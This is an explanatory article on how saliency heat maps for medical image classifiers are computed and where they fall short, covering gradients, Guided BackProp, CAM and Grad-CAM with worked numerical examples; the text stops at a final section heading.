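# Saliency and attribution heat maps in medical imaging: how Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp work, and their limits in the clinic

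## What is a saliency map, and why is one shown beside a medical scan?

A saliency map, also called a heat map or attribution map, is a coloured overlay that marks which parts of an image mattered most to a neural network's output. In radiology it usually appears as a patch of red and yellow over part of a grey chest X-ray or CT slice, next to a line such as "pneumonia: 82%". The network produces the percentage, and a separate calculation run on the trained network produces the colours. Guided BackProp, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are three widely used calculations of this kind.

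Such overlays dominate research on explaining medical AI to doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of an imaging model. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, which score each region or feature of the input for importance. Doctors want explanations because few of them would want to operate on a diagnosis given without reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of a pathology report that contains only the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%.

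### From pixels to a probability

The easiest way to see what the colours measure is to follow one X-ray through a real classifier. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. The model is old, but its steps are typical.

To a computer, the X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The software shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers, and rescales them to a standard range. It then passes them to a convolutional network, in which most layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. For a typical 3 by 3 kernel, the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine values underneath at each position and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which has high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. One kernel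 might pick out horizontal edges and another outlines, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) illustrate in *Convolutional neural networks*, a primer for radiologists.

The network applies two simple operations between convolutions. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling shrinks the grid, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. In a network such as CheXNet, which has 121 layers, later layers apply their kernels to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they detect more complex patterns on coarser grids. Five halvings reduce a grid from 224 cells a side to 7.

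At the end the network boils each of the last feature maps down to a single number, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds everything up. The total is the class score, also known as the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the sigmoid turns the score $s$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. When the classes are mutually exclusive, networks generally use a related function, softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to 100%.

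Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the network's weights on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that a program had extracted from the written radiology reports. Each label applies to a whole image and doesn't mark where the disease is. The network therefore had no correct locations to learn from, and people infer any location from the heat map afterwards.

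Most heat maps also use the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as one input or internal value changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2; if brightening it lowers the score, the gradient is negative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explained why the gradient might measure a pixel's importance. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for tiny changes to any one image it behaves approximately like one, with the gradients as the weights.

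Backpropagation, a calculation that runs backwards through the layers, produces all 50,176 gradients in one pass. Training uses the same calculation to work out how to adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. For a heat map, the weights stay fixed and the gradients are calculated for the image's pixels. Simonyan and colleagues also preferred the class score to the softmax probability, since one class's probability can rise simply because the other classes' scores have fallen.

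### One output, one model, one image

A heat map is a set of numbers about one output of one model for one image. Rajpurkar and colleagues also built a version of CheXNet with a separate output for each of fourteen findings, so it can produce fourteen different maps of the same X-ray. A map for pneumonia does not indicate whether the heart is enlarged. Retraining the network may also change the map, even if the X-ray is the same.

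A map can be drawn even for a class to which the model gives a very low probability. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They reasonably presented this as robustness, but it is awkward for a doctor, because a neat, well-placed map can accompany a probability of practically zero.

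Some methods get their numbers without gradients, or use gradients differently:

- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's output for the class falls.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many combinations of patches and fits a simple model to the outputs that result.
- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) credits each feature with its average contribution across combinations of the other features; some versions use gradients to approximate that average.

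### From numbers to colours

The raw numbers have no natural unit. In one map they might run up to 8 and in another up to 0.08. To draw either, the software squeezes the values into the range from 0 to 1 and looks up a colour for each, commonly blue at the bottom and red at the top. The usual recipe is min-max scaling, which *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes as the most frequent choice in research on locating objects with networks that learned only from whole-image labels:

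$$s'_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw value at one point, and the minimum and maximum come from the same map. For example, one patient might have a class score of 4, which means a 98% probability of pneumonia, and raw map values from 0 to 8. Another might have a score of −3, or about 5%, and raw values from 0 to 0.08. After scaling, the highest value in each map is 1, and the software colors both points the same red. Any map whose values are not all equal will therefore have a red spot, however weak the evidence.

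Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, ran into this problem with photographs of diseased barley grains. They divided every map in a set by one shared value, so that a weak map looks weak. They chose the 99th percentile over the maximum because a single outlier can stretch the whole scale. An outlier can also distort a single map by taking the red end of the scale and pushing everything else towards blue. Even without outliers, a scaled value is hard to put into words, a criticism that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes of a predecessor of Grad-CAM. After scaling by the maximum, each value is only a fraction of that map's own peak, not the chance that the tissue underneath is diseased.

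Several methods also produce negative values for pixels that count against the class. Software often drops the minus signs before drawing the map, and *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook on chest X-ray classifiers, warns that evidence for and against the class then gets the same colour. The redness of a map doesn't provide the probability a reader needs to judge the strength of a finding, or the shared scale needed to compare maps between patients.

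### Faithfulness, localisation and clinical value

Suppose the red patch lies over the lower right lung. A doctor might want to know whether the model's output depended on that region (faithfulness), whether the patch coincides with the abnormality an expert would mark (localisation), and whether seeing the patch leads to a better or faster decision (clinical value). People often treat a good answer to one of these questions as a good answer to all three.

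*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out separate tests for faithfulness, localisation and clinical value. To test faithfulness, a tester alters the model or the image, for example by erasing the highlighted region and checking whether the output changes. To test localisation, the tester measures how much the highlighted region overlaps an expert's outline. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Testing clinical value requires medical professionals to do the task with and without the map.

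Papers use these terms inconsistently. Lago and colleagues write "fidelity" for faithfulness and "plausibility" for agreement with the expert's marks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. This second sense is worth keeping separate from localisation, because a map can look right before anyone has measured whether it marks the right place. A pneumonia map that highlights one lung and avoids the shoulders is plausible to most viewers, even if the infection is in the other lung.

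A map can have one of these properties without the others. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this information is faithful but useless for finding a tumour. In the reverse case, the map highlights the lesion when the output depended on something else. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats this case as arguably more worrying, since nobody can tell by looking at the map that anything is wrong. A map that is both faithful and well placed can still be unhelpful if the radiologist had already spotted the lesion.

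Lago and colleagues recommend testing explanations in stages and dropping poor ones along the way. The first test is whether similar images get similar maps, followed by agreement with the expert, fidelity, and finally tests with readers. This order saves scarce expert time when the product is aimed at clinicians. But the map that exposed the background information would fail the test of agreement with the expert, even though developers should see it.

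### Shortcuts, and the scores that hide them

That classifier relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In real models, shortcuts can look medically relevant. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it, and models for pneumonia and COVID-19 have relied on signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine.

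*When Explanations Lie* describes a small network trained on children's chest X-rays with a deliberately planted shortcut. Every pneumonia image has a bright square in the top-left corner, and every normal image has one in the bottom-right. The network's accuracy was 1.000 on test images with the squares and 0.671 on the same images without them. The second score is only slightly better than answering "pneumonia" every time, because about 62% of the test images show pneumonia. The same kind of network, trained without squares, reached 0.875.

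The usual headline measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), would not have revealed this. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumonia was 0.768, which means it scores a random X-ray with the pneumonia label above a random one without it about 77 times in 100. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a network that ranked images by their corner squares would score a perfect 1 as long as the squares were there.

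An external test, which uses images from hospitals that supplied no training data, is a better way to detect whether a model relies on quirks of its training images. For example, a model trained on images from hospitals A and B could be tested on images from hospital C, where the machines and marker letters are different. CheXNet's test images came from the same collection as its training images. No patient appeared in both sets, so the model could not have done well by recognising individuals, but a quirk of the collection could still have helped it on both.

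### What people hoped the maps would do

If a heat map could reveal a shortcut from a single image, it would be an easy safety check that needed no data from a second hospital. Selvaraju and colleagues reported an early success with a network trained to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the search results were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. This was an easy case, though, because anyone could recognize the shortcut and it appeared in a definite part of the picture, whereas a difference in overall contrast between two hospitals' machines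 has no specific location.

Advocates also hoped that saliency maps would help people rely on good models more than on bad ones. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers visualisations that combined Grad-CAM with Guided BackProp, taken from two networks that had given the same correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average rating was 1.27 in favour of the more accurate network. Because every answer was right, the experiment could not show whether a map helps anyone reject a wrong one. This matters a great deal in medicine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Advocates hope that a radiologist who sees that the map highlights a label or an artefact will discount the prediction.

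People also hope that a saliency map will locate the lesion. Whole-image labels are easier to obtain than expert outlines, so a network that could point to the disease after training on labels alone would be useful. Rajpurkar and colleagues printed several encouraging examples with captions by a radiologist, but did not report how often the highlighted area matched the disease. One example shows a patient with a collapsed right lung and a chest drain. According to the caption, the model detected the abnormal lung. It may have, but the drain is on the same side of the chest, and a broad highlighted area there would fit the drain just as well.

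## How do plain gradients and Guided BackProp produce a map?

The simplest heat map is a picture of the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the minus signs, so a pixel counts as important whether brightening it raises the score or lowers it. Colour photographs have three values per pixel, and there they kept the largest of the three. For a grey image such as an X-ray, with class score $s$ and pixel brightness $x_i$, the map is

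$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the highest values to lie on the object. To test this, they entered the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with a network trained only on image labels. Since a gradient map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and had a segmentation program find the rest. Even with five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was also trained on marked object locations. The gradient therefore carries some information about location, although the colour matching also contributed to the result.

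### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if the image changed slightly. A doctor looking at a red patch is more likely to read it as contribution, or how much of the score came from that patch. A patch can contribute to the score and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose a pneumonia score rises from 0 to 4 as a patch of lung brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 4 however bright the patch gets. At a brightness of 0.8, the gradient is zero and the map is blank over the patch, yet blacking out the patch would remove all 4 points.

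This is called saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists it as a reason gradient maps miss important features. This is a problem in medicine because the most obvious abnormality may be the one that saturates the score. Integrated Gradients addresses it by adding up gradients along a path of images.

Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, with speckle loosely concentrated around the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed a photograph in tiny steps towards a copy that looked identical to a human, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient swung sharply, although the network classified the image correctly at every step. This is unsurprising in a network with ReLUs, which turn the score into a surface of many flat facets, so the gradient jumps whenever the image crosses from one facet to the next.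 Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision.

One common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $a_i$ would be exactly what pixel $i$ adds to it. The maps also look crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of this may come from the photograph, since multiplying by an image with a sharp edge puts a sharp edge in the map. A pixel with the value 0 also gets an importance of 0, whatever its gradient. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Nor could it highlight the dark, air-filled gap that a collapsed lung leaves on an X-ray. If the software has shifted the brightness values so that 0 is mid-grey, mid-grey tissue disappears from the map instead.

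SmoothGrad deals with the noise by averaging. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the mean of the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues liked the results best when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little improvement from averaging more than 50 noisy copies. They had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye on 200 images. Averaging can add noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) showed that some of the noisy copies contain values that no real image could have, and put the proportion of this extra noise at up to 12.6%. X-rays have large black areas, and at a pure black pixel about half of the random changes would push the value below the minimum.

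### Three ways back through a ReLU

Guided BackProp removes the speckle by changing the backward pass. It grew out of the deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which pattern in an image had activated a unit deep inside a network. They kept one unit's value, set the rest of its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse. At pooling layers, they put each value back where the maximum had been, using a recorded position called a switch. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches the ordinary gradient calculation except at the ReLUs.

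In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a network with no pooling layers and therefore no switches. The deconvnet produced poor pictures of this network's higher layers, so they combined the deconvnet's rule with the gradient's and called the result guided backpropagation.

Let $y$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back from the score. Each rule either passes $R$ on or replaces it with zero:

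- The gradient passes $R$ on if $y > 0$, that is, if the unit was active.
- The deconvnet passes $R$ on if $R > 0$, whether or not the unit was active.
- Guided BackProp passes $R$ on only if $y > 0$ and $R > 0$.

A network with two pixels and three hidden units is small enough to work by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

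$$s = -3h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the hidden units are 1, 3 and 0, and the score is $-3 + 6 + 0 = 3$, which gives a probability of 95%. In the backward pass, the units receive the signals −3, 2 and 1, which are their weights in the score.

The gradient blocks the signal at $h_3$ because $h_3$ was inactive. Pixel $x_1$ then gets $-3 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = -1$, and $x_2$ gets $-3 \times (-1) + 2 \times 1 = 5$. The deconvnet blocks the −3 because it is negative but lets the 1 at $h_3$ through, so $x_1$ gets $2 - 1 = 1$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + 1 = 3$. Guided BackProp blocks both, so each pixel gets only the 2 from $h_2$.

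| Rule | Signals passed by $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Map $(x_1, x_2)$ | Map after changing −3 to −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −3, 2, 0 | (−1, 5) | (−28, 32) |
| Deconvnet | 0, 2, 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Guided BackProp | 0, 2, 0 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Only the gradient predicts how the score will change. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the score to 2.9, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises it to 3.5, but Guided BackProp gives both pixels the same positive value. Springenberg and colleagues called Guided BackProp's output an "imputed" gradient, not a true one.

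The last column, where the weight is −30, is more worrying. The score falls from 3 to −24, and the probability from 95% to less than one in ten billion. The Guided BackProp map doesn't change, because the ReLU blocks negative signals of any size. If $h_1$ were a unit that detects evidence against pneumonia, multiplying its weight by ten would reverse the diagnosis without changing the map.

The gradient can also be misleading for larger changes. Multiplying the first map by the pixel values gives (−2, 5), which adds up to the score of 3. Blacking out $x_1$ leaves the score at 3, because $h_1$ switches off and $h_3$ switches on, but reading the −2 as the contribution of $x_1$ would lead us to expect a score of 5.

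### Why Guided BackProp redraws the image

Guided BackProp produces clean outlines of the objects in a photograph, but the outlines are nearly the same for every class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that this happens because the method partly reconstructs the input.

Their proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. At each small patch of the image, the map is a weighted sum of the kernels. Guided BackProp keeps only the kernels that responded to the patch and gives them all positive weights. Each of these kernels must resemble the patch at least slightly, or it would not have responded. Their other differences are random, so with many kernels they cancel and leave a copy of the patch. Together, the copies reproduce the image, whichever class score the calculation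 started from. With the true gradient, about half of the weights are negative, so the resemblance also cancels and the map is noise.

The theorem assumes that the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and that there are many kernels, though fewer are needed when the kernels are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 by 3 kernels would be enough for a close copy of a colour image. A network with 70,000 hidden units, each of which took the whole image as input, gave a poorer copy than a convolutional network with 64 kernels.

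Training breaks the assumption about the weights, so Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for trained networks. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so it removes patches without edges, and later layers remove more of the background, leaving a partial copy of the image. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, they found that the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer had very similar distributions. From this they infer that the backward signal looks much the same whichever class it started from. This step doesn't directly apply to a network such as CheXNet, which has no such layer and goes straight from its last feature maps to the score.

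*When Explanations Lie*, a 2019 paper by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, reports that the maps from Guided BackProp, the deconvnet and several related methods don't depend on a network's later layers, which settle the prediction. The paper, which shares its title with the chest X-ray notebook, is relevant to CheXNet because its experiments included ResNet-50, which ends in much the same way. Tests that replace a network's weights with random numbers provide separate evidence on this point.

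Nie and colleagues also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. On average, the two gradient maps differed far more than the two Guided BackProp maps. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided BackProp map hardly changed. The panda test is good evidence against Guided BackProp but weaker evidence for the gradient, because Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradients change sharply between indistinguishable images even when the prediction stays the same. A changed gradient map therefore need not reflect the changed prediction.

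Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, reached a similar result with a milder assumption, that the weights point equally often in every direction, whether or not they follow a normal distribution. They tested this on VGG-16 with several kinds of random weights, and the copies were worse when some directions were more common than others. They also judge the method less harshly than Nie and colleagues, who consider its maps unrelated to the decision in principle. They think a Guided BackProp map shows which information from the image got through the network, but not how much each part mattered. Such a map still doesn't explain why a network predicted pneumonia. But their view would explain why erasing the map's brightest pixels often does change the prediction, since those pixels feed many active units.

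### What the sharp edges are good for

People like these maps because they look like the image. On a chest X-ray, a partial copy made of edges would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the outline of any dense patch in the lung, all of which a radiologist would recognise. A simple edge detector can produce a similar drawing without access to the network, so the resemblance doesn't show that the network recognised these structures too. Smilkov and colleagues found Guided BackProp the sharpest of the methods they compared, but also the worst at separating two objects in one photograph. For a classifier with fourteen findings, it could produce fourteen nearly identical maps.

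Guided BackProp is better suited to its original job of showing what a hidden unit responds to. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if a chain of active units, with a positive derivative at every link, connects it to the output. The map therefore shows the features that excited the unit and omits those that inhibited it.

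Developers can learn a lot from pictures like this. Using the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus saw that the first layer of a leading network had kernels for very fine and very coarse detail but few in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts caused by moving the first layer's kernels four pixels at a time. They shrank the kernels from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and halved the step, which made the classifier more accurate. The deconvnet also showed that one unit was responding to grass in the background of photographs that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common.

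Zheng and colleagues use the approach to trace mistakes from layer to layer. In one example, a network mistook a magnifying glass for a bathtub. The photograph's colours and background faded in the higher layers, while a shape like a plughole became dominant. Guided BackProp also provides the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, while Grad-CAM locates the region.

### Training networks with cleaner gradients

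Instead of cleaning up the map, researchers can train a network whose gradients are cleaner to begin with. The usual way is adversarial training, which was invented to protect networks from imperceptible tampering. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change $\delta$ that does the most harm, and the network learns from the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

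Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the error on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

The two-pixel network, whose gradient was (−1, 5), shows the link with heat maps. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can lower the score most by raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$, which reduces it by $0.1 \times (1 + 5) = 0.6$ points. In general, the damage is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so a network that must withstand attacks has to keep this sum small. Cutting a gradient from 0.01 to 0 reduces the sum as much as cutting another from 1.00 to 0.99. Training therefore tends to remove the many small gradients that hardly help the network, and this removes the speckle they cause.

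Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The proof covers a close variant of standard adversarial training, in the limit of unlimited data and ever weaker attacks. In experiments with much deeper networks, gradients were also sparser when the attacks used in training were stronger. The researchers measured sparsity and accuracy, neither of which shows whether a map is faithful.

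The best evidence that adversarial training makes gradient maps more faithful comes from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Its test images contain a handwritten digit in one block and a meaningless square pattern in another, so only the digit can be used to predict the label. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. But a gradient measures local sensitivity exactly, so the ordinary networks were sensitive to the meaningless block. Adversarial training produced a different network with a tidier map, and a doctor can't use that map to understand the original network.

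In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, six experienced radiologists rated maps for X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and gave significantly better ratings to the tidier maps from adversarially trained models. Such models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, but here they were as accurate when the dataset was large and the network normalised real and altered images separately. This makes the approach more practical for hospitals. However, the ratings measure how interpretable the maps seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

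Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both human ratings of gradient maps and the maps' faithfulness. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with slight blurring of the feature maps added. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network each came from. To test faithfulness, the team removed pixels in order of their rank in the map and measured how far accuracy fell; a larger drop indicates a more faithful map. The images were small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

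| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the classification" (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

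The ratings rose by more than a point, while faithfulness barely changed. On a third set, of larger photographs, blurring raised the faithfulness score from 0.13 to 0.19, but accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 66.6%. Integrated Gradients maps improved on CIFAR-10 but got worse on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training alone also made the maps less stable in one respect, since they could change noticeably when the network's output had hardly changed.

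Adversarial training made the retrained networks far better at resisting deliberate attacks, but they were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the network they replaced. Judging by the maps, the participants trusted the retrained networks more.

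## How does Grad-CAM produce a map?

Grad-CAM starts from a network's last feature maps, the small grids that record the most complex patterns it detects, rather than from the image's pixels. It multiplies each feature map by a number that measures the map's importance to the class score, then adds the results together. Grad-CAM stands for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, and it grew out of a simpler method called class activation mapping (CAM).

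### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues designed CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) for networks that end as CheXNet does. In these networks, global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to its average, and a linear layer computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages.

If a feature map has a large positive weight for pneumonia, high values anywhere in it raise the pneumonia score. CAM therefore multiplies every cell of a feature map by that feature map's weight, and then adds the weighted grids together cell by cell. Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 1 and −0.5:

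$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$A^1$ might record a pattern typical of pneumonia, and $A^2$ a pattern typical of healthy lung. Both grids have an average of 1, so together they add $1 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the score. The only other part of the score is the bias, a constant that is the same for every image. The class activation map is

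$$M = 1 \times A^1 - 0.5 \times A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its cells sum to 2, which is four times the score minus its bias, and the grid has four cells. The same relationship holds for any network with this ending. Let $Z$ be the number of cells, $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $w_k$ its weight and $b$ the bias. The score is

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

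Subtracting $b$, multiplying by $Z$ and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$Z(s - b) = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

The full map is therefore the class score spread out over a grid. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that it is a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score and not an independent measurement of the decision. It shows where the score came from but can't confirm that the score is right. If a network wrongly gives a patient a high pneumonia score, the map still spreads that score over the image, and a patch of normal lung is a likely place for it to appear. A doctor who treats a pneumonia score of 82% and a red patch over the lung as two pieces of evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

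The map adds location, which the score alone doesn't contain. For example, a red patch on the patient's shoulder would be a good reason to distrust the prediction.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Many older networks, including VGG-16, don't end in average pooling. They pass the last feature maps through several fully connected layers, so no single weight links a feature map to the score. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain, which usually made classification 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a method that would work on a network as it was, so they used the gradient in place of the missing weight. Grad-CAM has five steps:

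1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and run the image through the network.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of that layer's feature maps, and average it over each feature map to get one weight per feature map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and then scale and colour it.

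Steps 2 to 4 in symbols are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

For a network that does end in average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM with the negative values removed. Raising one cell by 1 raises the average of its feature map by $1/Z$ and the score by $w_k/Z$, wherever the cell is. The gradient is therefore $w_k/Z$ everywhere, and so is its average. In the two-map example, the weights become 0.25 and −0.125, and the grid before step 4 is

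$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a quarter of $M$, and it sums to exactly 0.5. The factor of four disappears when the software scales the colours. Chapagai and colleagues found that the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015 on eight real X-rays, whose maps peaked at about 31.

### The evidence against

Step 4 breaks the link between the map and the score. In the example, it removes both −1 cells and leaves only the 4 in the top-left corner. Now imagine a second patient with the same $A^1$ but four times as much of the healthy pattern, so that $A^2$ contains 8s instead of 2s. If the bias is 0, the score falls from 0.5 to −1, and the probability of pneumonia from 62% to 27%. The full map changes to

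$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After step 4, though, both patients have the same Grad-CAM map, with a single red cell in the top-left corner.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because in photographs these tend to belong to other objects. For instance, a dog beside a cat may lower the network's score for "cat". In their tests, keeping the negative values raised the error in locating objects from 59.7% to 75.0%. But these tests measured only localisation, and a map can outline an object better while losing information about the network's decision.

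In medicine, evidence against a disease can be useful. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) gave a pathologist CAM maps, with the negative regions included, from a network that detects prostate cancer in tissue slides. The pathologist found that the maps picked out patterns of both cancerous and non-cancerous tissue. Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a way to show evidence against a class, which is to reverse the sign of the gradients before step 3. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

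### What the original paper tested

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, not medical scans. To locate objects, they used an ordinary VGG-16 and drew a box around the largest region above 15% of the map's maximum. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues and 57.2% for CAM on a retrained version of the network. A guess counted only if the class was also right, and VGG-16 got the class wrong for 30.4% of images. Grad-CAM therefore found a good enough box for about 62% of the images the network classified correctly.

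Grad-CAM's developers tested its faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs, recording how the class score changed and comparing the results with the heat maps. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided BackProp. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, but 0.254 is low for a map meant to show what the output depends on.

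In the appendix to the Grad-CAM paper, the maps looked best at the deepest convolutional layer and got worse at shallower ones. This is why most people use the last convolutional layer, even though its grid is the coarsest.

### A coarse grid with a wide reach

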